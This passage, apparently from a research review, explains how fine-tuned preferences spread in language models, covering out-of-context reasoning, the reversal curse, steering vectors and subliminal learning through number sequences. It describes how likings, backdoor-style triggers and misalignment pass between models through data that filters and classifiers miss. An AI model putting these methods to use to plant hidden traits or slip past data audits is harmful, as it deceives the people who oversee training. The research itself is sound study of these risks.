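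The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. In the setup that averaged 37%, GPT-3 always produced Quokka's sentence and gave the right calling code 60% of the time, but it never answered in German as Pangolin, the paper's main example. German answers appeared in a harder test, where the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant" and separate documents explained that a company called Latent had made Pangolin. With one prompt format, GPT-3 models answered most of these questions in German, although no model averaged more than 9% across all the tasks. The two German results come from different prompt formats, so the prompt's wording may matter as much as the number of reasoning steps.

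Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions, but acting on them was harder. A model that has read that Brindle's assistant always recommends Brindle cars might therefore repeat that claim long before it recommends a Brindle car itself.

Berglund and colleagues also measured spread between named entities. They took a small Llama model that had been trained on the descriptions and trained it further by reinforcement learning, using only prompts that asked Pangolin for a movie review. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 more for being in German. After 500 steps, 88% of the reviews were in German. A copy trained on everything except the Pangolin descriptions never learned to earn the bonus. German also became more common when the prompt named Barracuda, which the documents described as speaking French, or Narwhal, described as speaking Spanish. The increase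 for Barracuda was about a tenth as large as for Pangolin, and the increase for Narwhal was smaller still, so the spread ratio was roughly 0.1 or less.

### A city known only by its distances

Unlike the Pangolin documents, the training data in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) never state the fact that the model needs. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between real cities and places with code names such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every real city in the data was at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one, so no close neighbor revealed it. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized. Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples.

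When asked what City 50337 was, the trained models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They also assigned a 57% probability to the correct local food when the wrong options came from neighboring countries, although no training example mentioned food or a country. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them, so the trained models probably inferred the city's location during training rather than when answering.

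A dataset of praise also provides indirect evidence of the model's attitude. Together, Brindle's two thousand answers about airbags imply that the model favors Brindle about as clearly as the distances imply that the city is Paris, even though none of them contains that statement.

### Describing a habit nobody described

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested whether models can draw such a conclusion about themselves. They fine-tuned models to choose the risky option in various situations, without labeling it as risky. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more demanding test by another group. GPT-4o learned to make decisions using random weights for the attributes of each option, and could then report those weights fairly accurately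 without seeing its own choices.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of Betley's settings on open models: risky choices, insecure code, and a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word. It compared ordinary LoRA with the smallest possible adapter on one layer, and with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained habit.

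| Trained habit | LoRA on all layers | Smallest LoRA, one layer | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

These results don't prove that the models know anything about themselves. A model could answer "risk" to the question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" simply because training had made that word more likely everywhere. Asking the same question about somebody else would help test this. If the model also says the average pensioner prefers risk, training has made the word more likely in general. The experiment with random weights is harder to explain this way, because the model had to report how much each attribute counted.

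If models do make such inferences, one trained on praise for Brindle could infer that it is an assistant that favors the company. It could then apply that role to questions about Brindle's shares, its founder or a new factory, even if it had learned no attitude toward any of them, and the favoritism would spread without a halo effect.

The inference could also stay narrow. Bozoukov and colleagues found almost no similarity between the vectors for risky choices and insecure code. When they substituted one for the other, only 10% to 22% of answers described the habit they were asking about. So a model might learn that it praises Brindle's safety record without learning that it favors Brindle generally. None of these studies trained a preference for a company, so it isn't clear whether a narrow or a broad inference is more likely.

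### When the question runs the other way

Some information doesn't carry over even to a simple rewording. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the name and description in the same order. When the name came first in training, the model gave the right description 50.0% of the time when asked about the name, but never gave the right name when asked who fitted the description. When the description came first, it gave the right name 96.7% of the time, but the right description only 0.1% of the time. When asked for a name in the untrained direction, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

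The same seems to happen with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parent from one of the resulting pairs, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Models can reverse a fact like this without trouble when it is in the prompt.

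*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained only to get from A to B does not learn to get from B to A. The weights for the two directions occupy different blocks of a matrix. Training in one direction leaves the other block at zero, so the correct answer to a reversed question scores no higher than the wrong ones.

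Changing the training can remove the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks, answered about 80% of the reversed questions, while Llama answered none. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results on reversal tasks when models also trained on text with the word order reversed and the names left intact. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) suggests that such models may learn each direction as a separate fact. After training with hidden words, the models could answer in both directions, but their internal representations of the two directions remained far apart.

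Recent models have a smaller gap between recalling facts in their original order and in reverse. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among the facts that GPT-5 had stored, it recalled 82.9% in the original order and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason before answering reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. None of the models did worse on reversed multiple-choice questions. These results don't show that the reversal curse has gone, because a fact from Wikipedia may also appear in the opposite order elsewhere in the pretraining data, whereas the fact about the fictional Daphne Barrington did not.

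The order of name and attribute also matters when testing for a trained stance. All of Brindle's training questions mention Brindle, but a question such as "Which carmaker builds the safest cars?" requires the model to supply the name. A test that used only such questions might miss favoritism that could appear when the model chooses from a list that includes Brindle. Failing to supply the name can also be correct, because Brindle's cars can be safe without Brindle being the answer to every question about safe cars. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always give a valid inverse.

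Grok named Musk when a user asked for the greatest person in modern history. Training only on flattering answers to questions about Musk might not have been enough to produce that answer, although ordinary pretraining text includes his name both before and after descriptions of him.

### Nearly the same direction for every input

To learn a fact such as Barrington's, a model has to link two particular items. It can learn a taste for risk without such a link, by favoring risk all the time. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that LoRA often learns something close to this kind of constant tendency.

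The smallest LoRA adapter adds the following vector to a layer's output, leaving aside a constant scale factor:

addition = **b** × (**a** · **x**)

Here **x** is the list of numbers entering the layer, and **a** and **b** are lists that training adjusts. The product **a** · **x** is a single number, so the input can change the size and sign of the addition, but the addition always lies along **b**. A larger adapter adds several such terms, each with its own **a** and **b**, so it could change the output in different directions for different inputs.

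Wang and colleagues used an adapter with 64 terms on Gemma 3 12B, but the vectors it added mostly lay along one line. They gave the trained models an example from the training data and an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. For each text, they recorded the vectors that the adapter added at the last 20 tokens. They then compared all 40 vectors with one another using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Nearly all the values were close to 1.

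The comparison ignored the sign and length of the vectors, so it shows only that they lay along the same line. The researchers therefore tried adding one fixed vector instead of using the adapter. A vector extracted from a LoRA adapter trained on an arithmetic function worked about as well as the adapter in some early layers, but less reliably. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA when the model had to describe its attitude to risk, identify a hidden city or define a function.

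The proposed explanation is that the original model already represents ideas such as caution, and training finds a direction that strengthens one of them. In a model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to the learned direction included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Russian words for reduction. The vector for Tokyo had no readable words near it, so the explanation has less direct support in that case.

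Surprisingly, the model could answer the new questions about the cities and functions with an adapter on one layer, but almost completely failed with adapters on every layer, probably because these overfitted the training data. A smaller adapter may have less capacity to learn when a habit should apply. That might also explain why Drake and Eberstadt saw more misalignment after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, but nobody has tested this on their models.

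For the cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added their trained vectors only at the code name. For stances, this placement would limit how far the effect spreads. A vector that appears only at the word "Brindle" could affect any question about the company, much as an edited key retrieves the same value whether the question is about a person's job or birthplace, but it would not affect a conversation about poetry. If the vector appeared everywhere, it could also make the model praise a poem.

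A vector that is always present can have a conditional effect. In another task, the model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Adding a fixed vector made it do this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, apparently because later layers combined the vector with information about the trigger. Neither this model nor one trained with LoRA could report that it had a trigger.

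### Why a constant addition spreads

Suppose the model scores each possible next word *w* by multiplying its internal state **h** by a list of numbers **u** for that word. After training adds a constant vector **v**, the score becomes

**u** · (**h** + **v**) = **u** · **h** + **u** · **v**

The last term doesn't contain **h**, so the prompt doesn't affect it. If **v** raises the score of admiring words relative to neutral ones, it multiplies the odds of praise by the same factor in every conversation.

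In the earlier Brindle example, training raised praise for the cars' safety from 20% to 80%. The odds went from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. Applying the same factor to other invented starting rates gives this table:

| Question | Praise before | Praise after | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are Brindle's cars safe? | 20% | 80% | (trained) |
| Is Brindle's founder intelligent? | 30% | 87% | 0.95 |
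| Is this poem good? | 60% | 96% | 0.60 |
| Was the rival's worst recall handled well? | 1% | 14% | 0.22 |

The push is the same in each row, but the spread ratio varies from 0.22 to 0.95 because the starting rates differ. Comparing odds would avoid this. In the original example, praise for the founder rose only to 45%, which multiplies the odds by 1.9 rather than 16. In a model with those results, the push would be much weaker on questions about the founder, so a pure constant would describe it poorly. In real models, later layers can also weaken or redirect the addition.

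If all the training answers praise Brindle, a model can learn a constant lean toward praise, whatever the input, because this reduces the error on every example and nothing in the data penalizes praising a poem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They recorded models' activations on the first few words of random web pages, before and after narrow training, and averaged the differences. An AI agent that could inspect these differences and ask five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of 33 models. An agent that could ask fifty questions but had no access to the differences identified it in 39%.

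The researchers then took models trained on documents about false facts and removed the part of their activations that lay along the average difference. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting unrelated text, as one would expect if the constant were a form of overfitting. In the third model, replacing almost any direction did damage, so its result on unrelated text is hard to interpret.

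Mixing in ordinary web text weakened the trace, even at one web page for every ten training documents. With equal amounts of web text and training documents, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Mixing also made some models, especially a small Llama, learn the false facts less well. These results make the balanced control pairs a more plausible reason why hostility to Starbucks didn't spread to Boeing.

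### Tests from 2026

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the same idea to bad behavior. It averages the activation differences between a model and its narrowly fine-tuned copy on identical prompts. Adding that average during unrelated conversations can cause misalignment there, as the title indicates. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extends the account to traits that pass between models through number sequences.

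Similar evidence comes from image and video generators. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compared fixed vectors with a LoRA adapter of the same size, whose strength could vary with the input, and detected no advantage for the adapter. Random vectors of the same length made the images worse, so the direction mattered. However, these aren't language models, and the training rewarded general qualities such as attractiveness, for which a fixed vector is a sensible solution.

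*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) emphasizes the part of LoRA that does respond to the input. It treats each term of an adapter as a conditional steering vector, in which **a** determines when the term applies and **b** determines the direction it pushes. Both accounts follow from the same formula, but they differ on how much **a** · **x** changes between a question about Brindle and one about a poem. That change depends on the training data as well as the method.

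Most commercial training is also much broader than these experiments. Minder and colleagues found that general chat training left little or no readable trace in the models they examined. A constant vector therefore explains a model trained on two thousand answers about Brindle better than it explains Grok, unless xAI gave Grok a similarly narrow round of training near the end.

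## A liking passed on through text that never names its object

All of Brindle's training examples mention Brindle, and the hidden cities had code names. A model can also acquire a stance from data that leaves its object out. For example, preference data with almost no brands in it shifted models' preference from Nike toward Brooks. In the clearest case, *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favor owls by training it on lists of numbers. They use the term "subliminal learning" for the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that does not mention the trait.

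### Owls in, numbers out

The experiment uses two copies of one model. The researchers use a system prompt to tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves owls. They then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers, and it answers with more numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They discard any answer that contains anything else. They fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining requests and answers, without the prompt about owls. Finally, they ask the student for its favorite animal in many different wordings.

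The student names owls much more often than before. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, reports a rate of 60% for GPT-4.1 nano. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that loved cats, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B, named cats in 87% of its answers, up from about 1% before training. These results count as spread because the training data contained no questions about animals.

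Cloud and colleagues compared the student with the original model and with a second student, trained on numbers from a teacher that had no system prompt. The second comparison rules out that training on any numbers makes a model favor owls. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Misalignment passed to the student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find the traits in the data. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as "Language models transmit behavioural traits through semantically unrelated data".

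The numbers pass on the liking only to a closely related student. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of that model but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 influenced each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. Feng and colleagues later found a small exception. They trained Qwen and Llama students on the same million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama students named cats in a few percent of answers, but before training they had not named cats once in 1,000 answers.

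### One small step toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the shared origin matters. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and training then changes the teacher. If the student takes one sufficiently small step of gradient descent, adjusting its weights to better imitate the teacher's output, that step moves it toward the teacher, whatever the output is about.

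Equations in Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, lead to a short version of the argument. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ_T the teacher's weights after its training. J is a matrix that records how much each output on the student's training text changes when each weight changes slightly. If the teacher has not moved far, its outputs differ from the student's by about J(θ_T − θ₀). A student that reduces the squared difference then takes this step:

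student's step ≈ η Jᵀ J(θ_T − θ₀)

The small positive number η sets the size of the step. Multiplying the step by the teacher's own movement shows whether the two point the same way:

(θ_T − θ₀) · (student's step) ≈ η ‖J(θ_T − θ₀)‖²

The right side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on these texts unchanged, to this approximation. If the teacher took one small step toward favoring owls, the student's step can't make the student favor them less.

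In an invented example, a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and only *a* affects how often it names owls. Both start at 0, and training raises the teacher's *a* to 1 and leaves *b* at 0. On one number prompt, the model's output is 0.2*a* + *b*, so the teacher outputs 0.2 and the student, still at the starting weights, outputs 0. The student's first training step toward the teacher's output raises *a* by 0.04η and *b* by 0.2η, so it favors owls slightly more, although most of the change is in *b*. If the student keeps training on this prompt alone, it matches the teacher's output at about *a* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.19, where it barely favors owls. Adding a second prompt with the output 0.2*a* − *b* would rule out this solution, because only the teacher's weights fit both prompts.

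The example also shows why the theorem guarantees so little about a full training run. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) both note that the theorem covers a step taken at the shared starting point, and that later steps need not move the student toward the teacher.

A bigger gap between the theorem and the owl experiment is that a prompt created the owl-loving teacher, so its weights never changed and θ_T − θ₀ is zero. The argument applies directly only to fine-tuned teachers, which Cloud and colleagues also tested. Their experiment with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits matches the theorem better. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra ones that mean nothing. The teacher learns from labeled digits, while a student with the same starting weights learns only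 to copy the teacher's extra outputs. The student learns to recognize digits even though its training images contain none.

### Which numbers carry the signal

Zur and colleagues proposed that certain numbers are coupled to certain animals, so that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. A model chooses each token, a word or piece of text, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, but its internal state has only a few thousand dimensions, so some unrelated tokens have to share directions. If "owl" and "087" are coupled, a teacher that favors owls writes "087" slightly more often. A student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to write "owl".

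A prompt can produce the effect without any training. When Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B "You love the number 23", the probability that it would name the cat as its favorite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on numbers worked for 7. The numbers linked to an animal were also unusually common in most of the teachers' data. But when the researchers stopped the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, owl answers in GPT-4.1 nano fell only from 60% to about 28%, so rare numbers seem to account for part of the effect.

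Other experiments are harder to reconcile with coupling as the main cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* recounts that Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens without such links, and the liking still passed on. It also notes that students trained on cat numbers never name the cat as their least favorite animal, although a simple boost to the word "cat" should make that answer more likely too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers in the answers destroys the signal. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so frequency alone can't explain the effect.

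*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that coupling contributes in the number experiment but is not the main cause. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "coupling". *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four possible links between a number and an animal. Their probabilities may rise together, their output vectors may point in similar directions, a hidden state may reveal the animal, or that state may control the answer. Evidence for one link doesn't establish the others.

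Schrodi and colleagues located the signal in "divergence tokens," the rare places in a sequence where teachers with different favorite animals would write different next tokens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when Schrodi's team excluded these tokens from the student's training. This is good evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't explain why copying a few digits should change a model's favorite animal.

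### A prompt that acts like a vector

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* fills that gap with a version of the constant-vector account. The prompt about owls shifts the teacher's activations by roughly the same vector whatever the request. That vector makes the teacher more likely to mention owls in conversations about animals, and it also changes which numbers the teacher chooses, in ways specific to that model. A student can imitate the altered numbers by learning a similar vector, which also changes its answers about animals. This would explain how a teacher with the same weights as the student can pass on a liking, since the prompt makes the teacher act like a model with a vector added.

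The researchers calculated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its activations with the prompt and with a neutral prompt. When they removed this vector while the prompted teacher wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the liking. When they used the vector instead of the prompt, students acquired the liking. Resetting a trained student's activations along the learned direction removed more than half of the effect, so something else probably contributes. Students even learned random vectors, but these gave them no recognizable trait.

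The vector could also predict which likings would transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers added the teacher's vector to an untrained Qwen model and recorded how often it named the animal. These rates correlated at 0.75 with the rates after training on numbers. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and training on the numbers for those animals did not pass on the liking either.

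However, Feng and colleagues later got likings for rabbits and frogs to transfer strongly in the same Qwen model, using the smallest LoRA adapter and a higher learning rate. The vector test may therefore predict which likings pass on easily, rather than which can pass on at all.

The account also suggests why numbers rarely pass on a liking between model families. Two models may both have a direction for cats, but that direction need not affect their numbers in the same way. When the researchers added OLMo's own animal and emotion vectors to OLMo, it became worse at predicting numbers that a Qwen teacher had written under the matching prompts.

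### Constraints that strengthen the effect

Whether the liking passes on also depends on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues found the strongest effect with medium-sized LoRA adapters and none with full fine-tuning, and concluded that LoRA was responsible. Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using one learning rate for every adapter, because small adapters need higher rates. When they tuned the rate for each adapter, the smallest ones worked best. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the smallest adapter produced the 87% mentioned earlier and full fine-tuning only 3%. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the liking strongly.

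Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times was not a good substitute for training on new ones. The example with two weights suggests why. There, a second prompt ruled out a solution that would have remained possible however often the first prompt was repeated.

Penalties that discourage large changes to the weights also strengthened the effect. This is surprising because developers often use such limits to keep training from changing a model's other behavior. Feng and colleagues suggest that tight limits favor simple solutions, and that learning to prefer one animal is a simple change. In their students with small and medium adapters, one or two directions in each weight matrix accounted for nearly all of the liking. A more complicated habit transferred best with somewhat larger adapters. In that case, the model answered in French only when the question contained a woman's name.

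*Subliminal Steering* (2026) is further evidence that LoRA isn't essential. It replaced the teacher's prompt with a vector trained for the purpose, which passed on likings more reliably, including through full fine-tuning. The method could also make a student more likely to produce a specific phrase of several words.

The acquired liking can depend heavily on context. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt, 13% with no system prompt, and 20% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. For cats and eagles, activating the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect. A tester who changed the system prompt could therefore miss a liking. The form of the question matters too. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen"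 when asked for their favorite animal in one word, but brought up the trained animal when answering everyday questions.

### Many weak pushes

A more general explanation, from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, starts with the probability of whole answers. Let *s* be a system prompt, *p* a request and *r* an answer. The hypothesis, called log-linearity, is that

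ln P(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ φ(*s*) · ψ(*p*, *r*)

Here φ(*s*) is a list of numbers that represents the system prompt, and ψ(*p*, *r*) is another that represents the request together with its answer. About 10,000 numbers in each list are enough for a reasonable approximation. The effect of the owl prompt is then a single direction:

*v* = φ(owl prompt) − φ(no prompt)

The prompt changes the log probability of any answer by about *v* · ψ(*p*, *r*). If this value is positive for a list of numbers, training on the list pushes the student slightly toward favoring owls. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, point out that the teacher's answers are likely to have positive values because the teacher wrote them under the owl prompt. The exact change in log probability, averaged over the teacher's answers, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative.

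Suppose the average push is 0.01 per example, with random variation of 0.1. The push is almost impossible to detect in a single example. But over 10,000 independent examples, the pushes add up to 100, while the random variation in the total grows only to about 10. This would explain why people reading the examples one at a time find nothing.

Syla and Li also assume that different models have similar ψ vectors, which implies that some of these effects should pass between model families. Effects transmitted through preference data do pass between families, but those transmitted through number sequences barely do. The assumption may hold for ordinary language but fail for arbitrary numbers, which people rarely connect with animals in their writing.

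These explanations overlap, because coupled or divergent tokens could be the places where a vector leaves its mark. But they make some different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled tokens | Removing the coupled numbers ends the effect, but shuffling the numbers does not | The effect survived without coupled numbers, and shuffling destroyed it |
| Divergence tokens | Excluding the few places where teachers differ ends the effect | The effect disappeared |
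| Steering vector | Removing the vector from the teacher ends the effect, and vectors that don't work directly can't pass on a liking | Nearly all of the effect disappeared, but likings for rabbits and frogs could still pass on |
| Log-linearity | Weak pushes accumulate, and some affect other model families | More distinct examples had a stronger effect, but numbers barely affected another family |

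The steering-vector account has the best experimental support for number sequences, because researchers removed and restored the proposed cause. The log-linearity account is more useful for ordinary text, where likings do transfer between model families.

### From Gemma to Qwen in ordinary prose

In a November 2025 experiment, researchers replaced the numbers with short answers to everyday requests. Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote the answers while prompted to express a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The researchers removed answers that mentioned the target or obvious associations. They then told GPT-5-mini what the target was and removed any answer it flagged as possibly favoring the target. Student models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families still learned to name the target when asked for a favorite place, leader or religion, while models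 trained on ordinary answers did not.

Some students came to favor something close to the target. The data for Catholicism often produced a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy after the stricter filtering, and the data for Stalin often produced a preference for Lenin. Some students meant to favor the United Kingdom chose Ireland. The researchers counted these answers as failures, but they show that a liking can spread to a similar entity or miss its intended object altogether.

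Critics questioned whether this was subliminal learning, because some of the answers contained hints that a person could recognize. The New York answers suggested more public transit as a solution to climate change, and the Stalin answers often used the phrase "forging ahead". One critic wanted to reserve the term "subliminal learning" for signals that don't transfer between models, and expected that a capable model could guess the targets. Given 1,000 answers for each target and an explanation of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 identified New York, Stalin and the United Kingdom but missed Catholicism and Reagan. The researchers then retested the three targets it had identified, without mentioning subliminal learning, and it recognized only Stalin.

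The researchers agreed that their text was less subtle than number sequences, but they doubted that removing the most obvious hints would do much to stop the transfer. They suggested that both experiments worked through weak influences adding up. Another critic replied that these influences could have different origins. The connection between tweed and Britain exists in the world, so any model can learn it, whereas a connection between a number and owls may exist only inside one model.

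Later evidence supports the critics in part. Feng and colleagues examined similar data about Catholicism from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". In a sample, Gemini 3.5 Flash rejected about half of the answers with such words and only 2% of the others. Feng and colleagues then generated new data, and filtering it with Gemini roughly halved how often students with the smallest adapter named Catholicism. So subtle meaning probably accounts for much of the transfer. The half that remained could come from hints that Gemini missed or from a signal without meaning. Only a signal without meaning would resemble the owl experiment, and it should be much weaker in a different model family. Draganov and colleagues report that their transfer works whichever model writes the data and whichever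 model trains on it, which fits subtle meaning better than a signal specific to one model.

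## Sports teams, economics and political opinions

In three experiments from 2026, researchers trained language models to support sports teams, hold certain positions on economics or talk like Donald Trump. A reader could easily tell what the training data favored, but the data never covered the political questions that the researchers asked afterward.

### A favorite team, 99 times

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA. Every training example asked "What's your favorite sports team?" and answered with only a team's name. The answers were 98 teams from coastal states for one copy and 99 teams from the American South for the other. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative.

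That guess was reasonable, because there is evidence that language models associate sports teams with politics. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 sensitive requests from invented users who each supported an American football team. The more Republican a team's real fans were, the more the model's refusals resembled those it gave to self-declared conservatives (a correlation of 0.42). But GPT-3.5 was inferring a user's politics, whereas Terry's models would have had to infer their own. The link between teams and politics is also loose. *Do Sports and Politics Mix?* (2020) found that fans' preferences among presidential candidates followed their state's politics overall but differed between teams from the same state.

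Terry preregistered nine questions, each answered with a number from 0 to 9. Eight covered support for gay marriage, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), abortion, the Second Amendment, immigration, social welfare and each of the two main parties, and the ninth asked how big a problem climate change is. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both trained copies spread their probability more widely, and on some questions the center of the distribution moved by several points.

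The two copies' opinions mostly shifted in the same direction, which contradicts the prediction. Both supported the Second Amendment more than the original model did, but both also supported abortion. They occasionally gave extreme answers, such as 1 out of 9 for gay marriage and 0 out of 9 for ICE. The Southern copy sometimes gave the Democratic Party a 7.

To see how the models would explain such answers, Terry inserted an extreme answer into the conversation as if the model had just given it, then asked for the reason 50 times. The Southern copy sometimes defended a 1 for gay marriage by writing that it did not support gay marriage. At other times it wrote "My response should have been a 9", or defended marriage equality as a basic human right. The coastal copy's explanations were more often incoherent, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection" for a 9 on abortion.

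The trained copies' explanations of ordinary answers were about as confused as their explanations of extreme ones, although the original model could nearly always explain the ordinary answers. The confusion therefore doesn't show that the copies held extreme views weakly. They had recently been trained on answers a few words long, which may have made them less likely to explain any answer. One reply about the Democratic Party was only "Pragmatic Republicans", which resembles a team name.

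### Region or noise?

Random answers could produce some of these results without any change of opinion. Suppose the original model always gives gay marriage a 9, and training makes it choose a random digit from 0 to 9 30% of the time. Its average falls to 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 7.65, and it answers 1 about 3% of the time. The randomness alone makes the model seem more conservative and occasionally extreme.

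The models may even have learned this from the training data, which contain one question with nearly a hundred different answers. The best way to fit such data is to give each answer a small probability, and a model that learned to spread its answers on teams might do the same with digits. Terry suggests another possibility, that the models learned to express opinions at all, since the original model usually denied having any.

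It helps to separate what the two copies have in common from how they differ. If B, C and S are the average answers of the original, coastal and Southern models to one question, then

shared shift = (C + S) ÷ 2 − B

regional difference = C − S

General instability should show up in the first number, and a learned regional identity should show up in the second. Terry found clear shared shifts but no consistent regional difference. The data therefore favor general instability but can't rule out a weak regional effect, partly because some states are both coastal and Southern. The paper doesn't specify which dataset included teams from Florida.

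The most useful control would be a pair of models trained on equally long lists that each mix coastal and Southern teams at random. If these moved as far from the original model as Terry's did, region would not matter. Training each version several times would show how much two copies differ by chance. Asking half the questions in reverse ("how much do you oppose abortion?") would catch a model that gives high ratings regardless of the question. This is a risk because *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found that models trained on insecure code gave ratings near the top of the scale. A few questions about food or accents would also test whether the models had learned any regional association at all.

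Woodruff used this kind of control in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Training on unpopular tastes made models broadly misaligned, and variations of the data showed that this was because the tastes were unpopular, not because the models were trained on tastes.

Fine-tuning a model on text with no political content can still change its political scores. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small models on political and neutral datasets. The test has 62 agree-or-disagree statements and scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian. Neutral data changed a score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and political data in 24. These counts ignore the direction of the change, so they don't show whether political data shifts scores more consistently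 in one direction than neutral data does.

### Two hundred answers about economics

The direction was consistent in a second experiment. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, had a Claude model answer 200 technical economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. The answers are dry and defensible, and they don't mention parties or politicians. When asked about the best tax base, for example, the Claude model warned from the right-leaning perspective that taxing capital discourages investment. From the left-leaning perspective, it recommended taxing capital income and wealth because they are concentrated at the top.

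To measure how far the effect reached, Graham and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning), and calculated

shift = average score after training − average score before training

They averaged the shifts within each category of questions. They define breadth as the range of categories where the average shift differs significantly from zero.

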